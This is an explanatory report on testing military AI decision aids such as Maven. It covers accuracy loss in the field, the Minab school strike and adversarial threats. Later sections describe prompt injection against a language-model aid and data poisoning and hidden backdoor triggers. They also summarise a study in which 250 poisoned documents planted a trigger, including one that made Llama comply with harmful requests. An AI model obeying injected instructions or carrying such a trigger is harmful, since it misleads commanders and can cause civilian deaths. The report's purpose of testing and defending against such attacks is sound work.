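# Testing Military AI Decision Aids Under Adversarial Conditions

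## What military decision aids do and how they are tested

A military decision aid is an AI system that gives a commander or staff officer information, rankings or recommendations but does not itself act on them. One aid may mark vehicles in drone video, while another may rank possible targets by importance or draft a plan for the staff to discuss. Armed forces want such systems largely because their sensors collect more data than their analysts can review. As a civilian comparison, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

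An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. With a decision aid, a person decides whether to attack, though some aids also carry that person's order to the unit that fires. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders distinguish AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it, from AI that controls it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision aids. They reject the presumption that an aid leaves human judgment intact, because it shapes the choice before a person makes it. An officer choosing from a ranked list of twenty sites, for example, may never consider a site the aid left off.

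Most public documents on these systems are American, as is the aid with the fullest public description, the Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir builds this software platform for Maven, a wider Pentagon program that began in 2017, but press accounts call both "Maven". NATO allies also use the platform. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense institute RUSI, warns that as such tools become routine, militaries risk giving up human consideration to gain speed.

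### From sensor feed to human decision

Suppose a missile launcher is parked under trees beside a road. The feeds are drone video of the spot, radar images from a passing satellite, and a radio call that a listening post picks up nearby. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS.

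The next step is fusion, in which the software converts the different formats and places everything on one map, so the video, radar image and radio call appear together at the same location. Analysts used to do this by hand, moving between disconnected systems and sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said collecting the data took 97 percent of their time.

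Computer-vision models then search the images for objects they were trained to recognize. They return a label and a position for each object, usually with a score for how strongly the image matches the label. Maven draws a yellow box around the object on the user's screen, and a human analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the user selects the launcher as a target, another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same interface and watch the result through the same feeds.

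The human's remaining role is clearest when the options get worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an illustrative case in which a target prepares to move and an analyst asks the aid for new options using only the weapons already in the area. The aid returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

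An older staff procedure surrounds all this software. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following *The Economist*'s Shashank Joshi, sets out six steps:

1. A commander asks for targeting options.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions.
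4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue orders to the units.

Maven compresses some of these steps. An error in an early step, such as an outdated entry in the target database, can pass through the later steps and appear to be established fact.

### Targets, plans and predictions

Identifying and ranking targets is the best-documented use. Maven does this, as does Project Talon, a US Army system. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* page describes Project Talon as recommending targets for long-range artillery while a soldier makes the final decision. Testers can check whether an object identified as a launcher really is one. A ranking is harder to score because a target's importance depends on the commander's goals.

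Other aids generate courses of action, which are possible plans for reaching a military objective. The staff compares these plans before the commander chooses one. Narrow aids pair a target with an aircraft and a bomb, while broader ones outline an operation using a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* said Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. Testers have no answer key for this work, because two competent staffs may prefer different plans and only one can be tried in a war. They have to rely on expert judges or simulated conflict instead.

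Predicting enemy moves is the least publicly documented use of decision aids. CSIS recounts that Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used a language model for "simulating battle scenarios". Neither account gives an accuracy figure. Even a complete log of predictions would be hard to score, because if a commander acts on a forecast and the enemy changes plans in response, the forecast will look wrong even though it may have been right.

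Officials' own assessments are similarly uneven. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik says automated target recognition has "really earned its place", while automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today".

### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. Within a week, the Washington Post had reported that American forces used Maven to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026), a partial reprint, attributes the account of Maven's role to three unnamed people familiar with the system. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays the Post's report that Maven suggested "hundreds" of possible targets during preparations,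 with coordinates and a ranking. The 1,000 figure is therefore a count of targets struck, and the public accounts do not establish how many of them Maven proposed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets, a claim the relayed reporting does not fully support.

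The larger figure comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said the campaign used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Breaking Defense reports. That averages about 340 targets a day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* traces a matching count to a White House statement of April 8. The Pentagon also told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent month to month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools cut hours or days of work to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop notes that he did not name a particular system.

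These are measures of volume and speed, and a fast system can still be wrong. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson as saying that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. If so, nobody can calculate whether strikes that used AI went wrong more or less often than the others.

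It is also unclear what each part of Maven did. Defense One infers that Claude was an add-on that helped operators work with Maven's other models and did not recommend targets. The Post's sources, as reported secondhand, credit the combination of Claude and Maven. Testers need to know each part's role because parts get replaced, and test results for one language model are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform. After a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the government ordered agencies to phase out Claude within six months.

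On the first day, American missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although commercial imagery showed that walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. In 2019 an analyst had noted changes at the site in a different system. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that finding such deficiencies was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

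Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame human error. The two accounts both start from stale information that people failed to correct, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give the staff's reliance on Maven. A test of how well Maven's vision models recognize vehicles would not have caught the old database entry or the staff's mistaken expectation. Palantir later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays one person's claim that the function has already found some anomalies.

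By September 2026 every US combatant command used Maven, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports.

### What developers and independent testers measure

A developer building a launcher detector starts with images that people have labeled and divides them into training, validation and test data. An algorithm uses the training data to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developer uses the validation data to choose between versions of the model and to set the threshold, the score above which the system flags an object. The developer saves the test data until the end to measure performance on images that played no part in those choices. If the developer keeps adjusting the model after seeing the test results, the test data become more validation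 data, and the results will overstate the model's performance. An independent tester may therefore keep another set that the developer never sees.

Testers usually describe such a detector by its recall, the share of real launchers it finds, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If the test images contain 500 launchers and the model flags 600 objects, of which 450 are launchers, its recall is 450/500, or 90 percent, and its precision is 450/600, or 75 percent. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Recall and precision don't determine how many missed launchers are worth one false alarm, which is a military question.

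Scores like these belong to developmental testing, which is done by or with the developer during design and checks whether a system meets its specification. Operational testing, done by an independent body, checks whether the system works in its mission, with typical users and realistic threats. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional sequence. The program office writes a master plan with pass marks and decision points. The Air Force Test Center then conducts developmental tests, and its 96th Test Wing covers command-and-control systems. A system that passes moves on to operational testing, and can enter service if it succeeds there or returns to developmental testing if it fails.

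The committee concluded that this sequence, which served aircraft well for decades, fails for AI. It was certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training data, so developers would have to monitor, retrain and retest them throughout their use. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this, and cited Project Maven as a capability the service had added to a major program after fielding, outside the usual acquisition route. Kane and Chaudhry add that language models do many tasks and change constantly, unlike the narrow, fixed systems the Pentagon had fielded for years.

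Since nobody can stage a war in order to test software, testers use substitutes:

- A simulation is a model, usually a computer program, that calculates how a situation develops from stated starting conditions and rules.
- A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for opposing sides and a set procedure determines the results.
- A live-virtual-constructive exercise joins real troops with real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in a single scenario.

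The best-known evidence for Maven comes from exercises. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 soldiers using Maven in the 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq invasion. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of judgment. The comparison is much stronger evidence about staffing and speed than about judgment.

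A system can also meet its specification without accomplishing the mission. Former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that AI systems in the Iran war largely performed their tasks as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

Even for the narrow task of recognizing objects, a single score can hide large differences in accuracy across conditions. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has changed since then, so these figures should not be taken as its current accuracy, but they do show how much an average depends on the conditions tested. A good score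 reported by a developer can therefore leave unknown how the aid would perform in a real headquarters, on unfamiliar ground, against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

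## Why accuracy changes between the developer's tests and the field

A decision aid can lose accuracy in the field even without enemy interference. The weather changes, a unit moves to another region, a database goes out of date, or a supplier replaces one model with another. These changes cause what engineers call distribution shift, a difference between the data they used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use.

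Statisticians write P for the distribution of cases in the test, meaning how often each combination of image and correct label occurs, and Q for the distribution in the field. They also choose a loss, L, which puts a cost on each answer, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The harm from a shift is the model's average loss in the field minus its average loss in the test:

gap = E_Q[L(f(x), y)] − E_P[L(f(x), y)]

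Here x is the image, y is the correct label, f(x) is the label the model gives, and E is the expected (average) value over cases from Q or P. A detector that mislabels 5 percent of objects in the test and 20 percent in the field has a gap of 15 percentage points. Some shifts produce no gap. The developer can estimate the test average from the test data, but estimating the field average requires correctly labeled field data, which isn't available before the war starts.

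### How the field can differ

The inputs often change while the correct labels stay the same. A launcher under snow is still a launcher, but its image may look unlike anything in the training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force study, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from those conditions. The chapter also lists slower causes, including changing landscapes in satellite images, dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software.

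The background also affects accuracy. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models' success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The figures are secondhand, but the explanation is plausible because a model can learn the background along with the person.

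Targets can also be rarer or more common in the field than in the test, even if they look the same. This changes how much a user should trust an alert, as the example below shows.

A change in what a signal means is harder to detect. Suppose a model learns from past cases that fuel trucks outside a warehouse indicate a military depot. If a civilian haulage firm takes over the warehouse, the same image now has a different correct label. Someone has to find out about the new tenant, because neither a better camera nor more of the old images would help.

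### Why rare targets produce unreliable alerts

A hypothetical detector finds 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of other objects. Targets make up 30 percent of the objects in the developer's test but only 1 percent in the field.

| | Developer's test | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Targets among them | 3,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 2,700 | 90 |
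| Other objects wrongly flagged | 140 | 198 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 95% | about 31% |

The detector still distinguishes targets from other objects as well as before, but the field contains 99 other objects for every target. Wrongly flagging 2 percent of them produces about two false alarms for every target, so false alarms outnumber the targets it correctly flags. The detector's precision (the last row of the table) is rp / (rp + a(1 − p)), where r is its recall, a is the share of other objects it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all objects that are targets. To restore 95 percent precision in the field without lowering recall, the developer would have to cut a from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent.

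Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector makes 440 errors in the test (300 missed targets and 140 false alerts) and only 208 in the field. If all errors are weighted equally, the average loss falls from 4.4 to 2.1 percent and the gap is negative, even though the aid is now much worse for an officer who acts on its alerts. The gap becomes positive only if a false alert is given more than five times the weight of a missed target. Choosing these weights is a military judgment, which a developer makes by default when counting all errors equally.

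Developers have a good reason to fill a test set with targets, because 100 targets would give only a rough estimate of the share the detector finds. To avoid misleading users, they can report the rates of missed targets and false alarms separately and recalculate the reliability of alerts for several plausible shares of targets in the field.

### Confidence that stays high

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target recognizer that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. The program performed well under ideal conditions, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly overhead.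 It was right about 25 percent of the time, though its stated confidence was 90 percent. Simpson attributed the errors to the training data.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change reduced accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test of an experimental program. His example is good evidence that confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses, but weak evidence of how often fielded systems fail.

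The confidence stayed high because a recognizer calculates it from the image alone. A typical model gives each possible label a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels and the usual conversion, a raw score 2.2 points higher for "missile" than for "truck" always gives 90 percent confidence in "missile", whether or not the image resembles the training data. If a strange angle happens to raise the "missile" score, the confidence rises too. The model also has to divide the 100 percent among the labels it has, even when none of them fits the object. The National Academies committee says that AI models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside their training data.

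Developers can calibrate a model by adjusting its scores until about 90 percent of the test objects marked "90 percent" really are targets. The adjusted scores then depend on the share of targets in the test. Suppose 30 percent of the test objects are targets, and the invented detector gives some objects a well-calibrated score of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds were 30 to 70, so the evidence in the image multiplied them by 21. In the field, where 1 percent of objects are targets, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 21 to 99, or a probability of 17.5 percent. The screen will still show 90 percent unless someone corrects the software for the rarer targets.

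More varied training images would reduce the risk. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from many angles are much harder to get. Defense One notes that researchers increasingly generate synthetic images from real ones. These help only to the extent that they reproduce the differences real sensors will encounter.

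### Maven outside the desert

The 2024 figures for Maven, about 60 percent overall and below 30 percent in bad conditions, come from an army already using the system. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, says the 84 percent figure for human analysts came from those working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that tested Maven for targeting. It also says that Maven's training data emphasized deserts and that the system's success rate dropped elsewhere. Air Force Times links the lowest figure to bad weather or poor visibility, so it is not a measure of accuracy in snow alone.

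In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the AI wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. Staff collected more satellite images and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. *Point, click, destroy* says that the algorithms also had difficulty with tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

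Retraining seems to have helped. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. By May 2022, after some technical problems in Ukraine, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukrainian forces, with 267 on its busiest day. The staff probably found the system useful if they passed on that many, but the count doesn't measure how many were correct.

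In 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, still gave Maven a "C". In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, he says that people stand over the analysts every 90 days to check them as they confirm Maven's labels, and that the results have improved every time since the first baseline in 2020. He gave no percentages, and these gains may not carry over to another region or sensor.

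Moving Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drone cameras has been difficult. Developers fed the algorithms a lot of data on Chinese vessels, and Manson says they could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. But in March 2026 she still described target recognition on drones as unsuccessful. She attributes much of the difficulty to late deliveries and the work of fitting AI to many kinds of drone, so distribution shift can explain only part of it. None of these later accounts gives an accuracy figure to replace those from 2024.

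### Old records and missing feeds

Sometimes the image is fine but the database record is wrong. At Minab, the database entry was correct until the site changed. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that analysts reviewed the building several more times after an analyst's 2019 remark, but nobody updated the targeting database. Official targeting data still rely on MIDB, a 1980s system that often depends on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

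Outdated targeting data was a problem long before Maven. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for low-priority places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When the Pentagon began updating several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, the critical ones alone took more than a year. Even slow change adds up over such periods. If, hypothetically, 3 percent of sites changed use each year, about 26 percent of the entries would be wrong after ten years without updates.

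A warning on the screen may not be enough, either. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged old information, but commanders who wanted to move quickly disregarded the alerts. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, a reasonable priority that left fixed sites such as the school with the oldest data. These accounts rely on unnamed sources. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest.

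Missing feeds also cause errors. If cloud hides the launcher from the satellite's camera and the link to the listening post fails, the software could drop the launcher from the map, leave it at its last known position, or estimate its position from the remaining feeds. Carelessly designed software might also record a lost radio feed as radio silence, which makes an active site look abandoned. The developer won't discover these errors by testing with every feed working. Feeds also tend to fail together, since the storm that spoils the satellite image may ground the drone that would have checked it. An enemy can create the same gaps by jamming.

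### Errors that build up before a recommendation

A recommendation depends on several steps, each of which uses the previous step's output. Suppose an aid labels an object correctly 90 percent of the time, locates it correctly 95 percent of the time, matches it to the right database entry 90 percent of the time and pairs it with a suitable weapon 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all four steps are right in only about 73 percent of cases (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). A developer who tests each component separately would see only the four higher scores.

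Real errors often share a cause, which weakens the checks meant to catch them. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of wrongly listed sites, both will miss only 1 percent. But if both look the site up in the same outdated database, the second may miss every site the first missed, so the share that both miss stays at 10 percent.

Minab fits this pattern, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* lists compressed targeting timelines among the other failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. If Maven did, the recommendation may have looked like a fresh judgment to a reviewer but added no new information about the building.

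### When tactics or software change

There are few real battles on which to train aids that predict an enemy's moves, so developers may use exercises and doctrine, the official principles that guide how an army fights. Such a model might learn that a launcher travels with a command vehicle and a supply truck. If an irregular force hides one launcher in a vegetable truck, the model may rank the truck low because it has no escort. The reverse can also happen. Maven began during wars against insurgents, but in Ukraine its models had to find columns of tanks.

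Replacing a model can cause a shift even if nothing outside the headquarters has changed. Suppose the staff sets the aid to flag every object that scores above 0.8 because the old detector scored most launchers that high. A new detector might separate launchers from trucks more accurately but give the same launchers 0.7, so the aid would stop flagging them. Ranking software that developers tuned to the old scores would go wrong too. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalize from particular test results.

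The overnight retraining in Ukraine was a replacement of this kind. It was probably the right choice, since the old models couldn't handle conditions there. But the earlier test results no longer applied to the software in use, and training on new images can make a model less accurate on the old ones. Armed forces don't always choose when to replace a model. Kraus recounts that Maven kept using Google's algorithms after Google's contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

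The wording of a question is part of a language model's input. Manson said in 2026 that such models tend to agree with the questioner and that several studies had found a tendency toward escalation. A developer might test an aid by asking "What is this convoy?", while an officer in a hurry types "Confirm that this convoy is military." The developer's test would then be poor evidence of how accurately the aid answers the officer.

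In February 2025, the Pentagon's testing guidebook left the problems particular to generative AI to later editions. Planning software can also overlook a condition that a human planner would consider. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that some AI-generated plans in a 2025 Air Force experiment failed to account for the weather. Neither Manson's remarks nor the report on the experiment compares a language model's error rate before and after conditions changed, so the size of the accuracy loss for military language models remains unknown.

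## How an enemy can make a decision aid give bad advice

Clouds and outdated databases cause errors that may help either side, but an enemy can choose which error to cause, and when and where, and can repeat whatever works. To learn how an aid will perform in war, testers therefore have to describe the enemy as well as the conditions.

### The threat model

Security engineers call this description a threat model. It covers what the enemy knows about the aid, which inputs the enemy can reach, how much time and money the enemy can spend, and what the enemy wants from the aid. For the launcher under the trees, the threat model might describe an enemy who knows that the other side uses image recognition but has no copy of the software. This enemy can alter anything within ten meters of the launcher, has two hours and a few hundred dollars, and wants to keep the aid from flagging the launcher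 for one night.

Attackers differ most in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internal numbers, while one with gray-box access can only run a copy and see its answers. Many battlefield enemies would start with much less, perhaps press reports and a record of which sites were bombed.

An enemy can also mislead a decision aid without touching the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, a program manager at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, says defenders have focused too much on the model and must also consider its surroundings, sensors and data links. Even an irregular force that can't break into a military network can move trucks, hang nets and post false reports online.

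The enemy's goal determines what testers should measure. An enemy who wants to hide launchers tries to make the detector miss them, which lowers its recall. One who wants the other side to waste missiles tries to make it report false targets, which lowers its precision. Another might try to draw a strike onto civilians, and neither measure captures that. An attack can also succeed by causing a few public failures that persuade officers to stop using the aid, even if its other answers are correct.

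### Attacks on what the aid sees and reads

The oldest attacks are camouflage and decoys, which mislead the model even when the camera records the scene accurately. In an experiment cited by the National Academies committee, an image classifier labeled altered stop signs as speed limit signs. A military detector might miss a disguised launcher or flag a dummy, which the ranking software could then place above real targets. Testers need to vary the disguise, the number of decoys, the distance and the viewing angle. They should also vary the mix of sensors, because a dummy that looks right on video may give off the wrong heat. False radio signals can similarly put a nonexistent unit on the fused map.

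An enemy who jams the heat sensor just as a dummy target comes into view removes the evidence that would have exposed it, and the aid may then recommend striking the dummy. Testers should cut feeds separately and together, at the worst moments, and check whether the screen shows the user what is missing. Maven's 179 data sources make 15,931 possible pairs, so testers can't try every combination. They have to start with the feeds this enemy can reach.

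An enemy can use false text to mislead a decision aid that relies on a language model. CBS News (2026) reports, citing military and industry sources, that Maven's user interface in the African Lion exercise relied on Claude to query and summarize data. If an enemy forges a report that the launcher has left, such a model may summarize the report accurately and still give the commander a false picture. Five posts that copy one rumor can look like five sources. In an attack called prompt injection, an enemy hides an instruction in text so that the model follows it instead of treating it as evidence. The resulting summary might leave out a site or express unjustified certainty.

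Testers can check for this by giving the aid the same question with and without the false documents, and by varying how many there are, where they come from and how well they agree with genuine reports. Real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defenses, according to NIST, the US standards agency, so a fixed set of documents would soon become outdated. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting the model's sources and linking each claim to the original document so that an analyst can check it.

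Some attacks don't change the aid's current recommendation but gather information for a later attack. An enemy who can send many queries to an aid may be able to reconstruct part of its training data, which the National Academies committee calls an inversion attack. If the data contain almost no snow scenes, the enemy can plan to move in snow, when the aid will probably be less reliable. Testers should vary the number and type of queries and measure how much an outsider learns. Limiting the rate of queries helps. Training on examples of known attacks can make a model more robust, but the committee warns that too much of this training could reveal which attacks the developer prepared for.

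### Attacks on what the aid learns

An enemy can also corrupt the examples from which a model learns. Armed forces are most vulnerable to this when they retrain a model during a war, as Maven's staff did in Ukraine, because many of the new images show the enemy's vehicles. An enemy who expects this can stage scenes for the cameras. The retrained model might become less accurate overall, which testers should be able to detect with an independent test set. Or it might fail to recognize one type of vehicle, which testers could miss if their test set contains few vehicles of that type. Testers can retrain copies of the model with different amounts of corrupted data and compare them on the same images, withheld from training.

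According to the National Academies committee, keeping training data separate from operational networks blocks some attacks but slows the retraining that an army needs when conditions change. An enemy who tampers with the training data and also reaches the test data can remove the cases that would have exposed the tampering.

Hidden triggers, or backdoors, are even harder to find. The model learns to give a wrong answer when a certain mark or phrase appears and behaves normally the rest of the time. For example, it might leave a launcher off the target list if the launcher has the right mark on its roof. Testers can't try every possible trigger, because even a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion candidates. The committee therefore suggests building monitors to detect unusual drops in performance during use, although these may miss a trigger that affects one launcher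 on one night. To test a monitor, a tester can plant a known trigger in a copy of the model, vary its form and effect, and see whether the monitor raises an alarm.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether a few false documents can harm a large language model, given how much text it learns from. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all, repeating each combination three times.

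The trigger worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

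The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They planted a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Phrases that only resembled the trigger rarely set it off, so a tester who came close to the right phrase could still see normal behavior.

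These results don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a military aid. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior that any officer would notice, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler one, such as acting harmfully only in certain situations, would take more documents. They also did not test whether the trigger survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that switched the model from English to German. The study gives good reason not to rely on the size of the training data for protection, but it is weak evidence about how likely a successful attack is.

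### Average loss and worst loss

A test score usually estimates an average, the E_P[L(f(x), y)] of the previous section. An enemy is looking for something else:

worst loss = max E_P[L(f(a(x)), y)], over all attacks a in A with c(a) ≤ B

Here, a is an attack that turns the input x into a(x), A is the set of attacks the enemy can carry out, c(a) is the cost of an attack and B is the enemy's budget. The correct label y stays the same. If the enemy corrupts the training data instead, the attack changes the model f.

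Suppose an enemy can hang a net over a launcher in 50 equally cheap ways, and a detector finds 90 percent of launchers when the net is hung in 49 of those ways but only 10 percent when it is hung in the last. If a test uses each way equally often, the detector misses 11.6 percent of launchers on average. An enemy who discovers the weak case will use it every time, and the detector will miss 90 percent.

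A tester could check all of 50 arrangements, but in practice there may be millions. If one arrangement in 100,000 defeats the detector, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such arrangement. Even if one appeared, it would raise the measured error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. The same sample would measure an average error rate near 10 percent to within about 0.6 points, so the tester can know the average well without knowing the worst loss.

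Finding rare failures requires a search that uses each result to choose the next attempt, and this is a large part of a red team's work. The worst possible loss is at least as large as the loss from any failure the search finds. A more patient enemy might still succeed even if the search finds no failures.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

The clearest experiments on this difference come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which gave it a chance to find and correct its weaknesses.

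The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves and had gray-box access, which let it use KataGo's network to predict replies. It began against weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

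The second attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Even at ten million steps per move, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games, though with so few games its true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 58 to 84 percent. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

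Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by exploiting one weakness. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture, so a user watching it would have had almost no warning.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training, and the old attacker stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defense and two others would withstand newly trained attackers. In one of the other two, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker again, for nine rounds. The table shows results for both kinds of retraining, with different attackers in different rows.

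| KataGo's defense | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |

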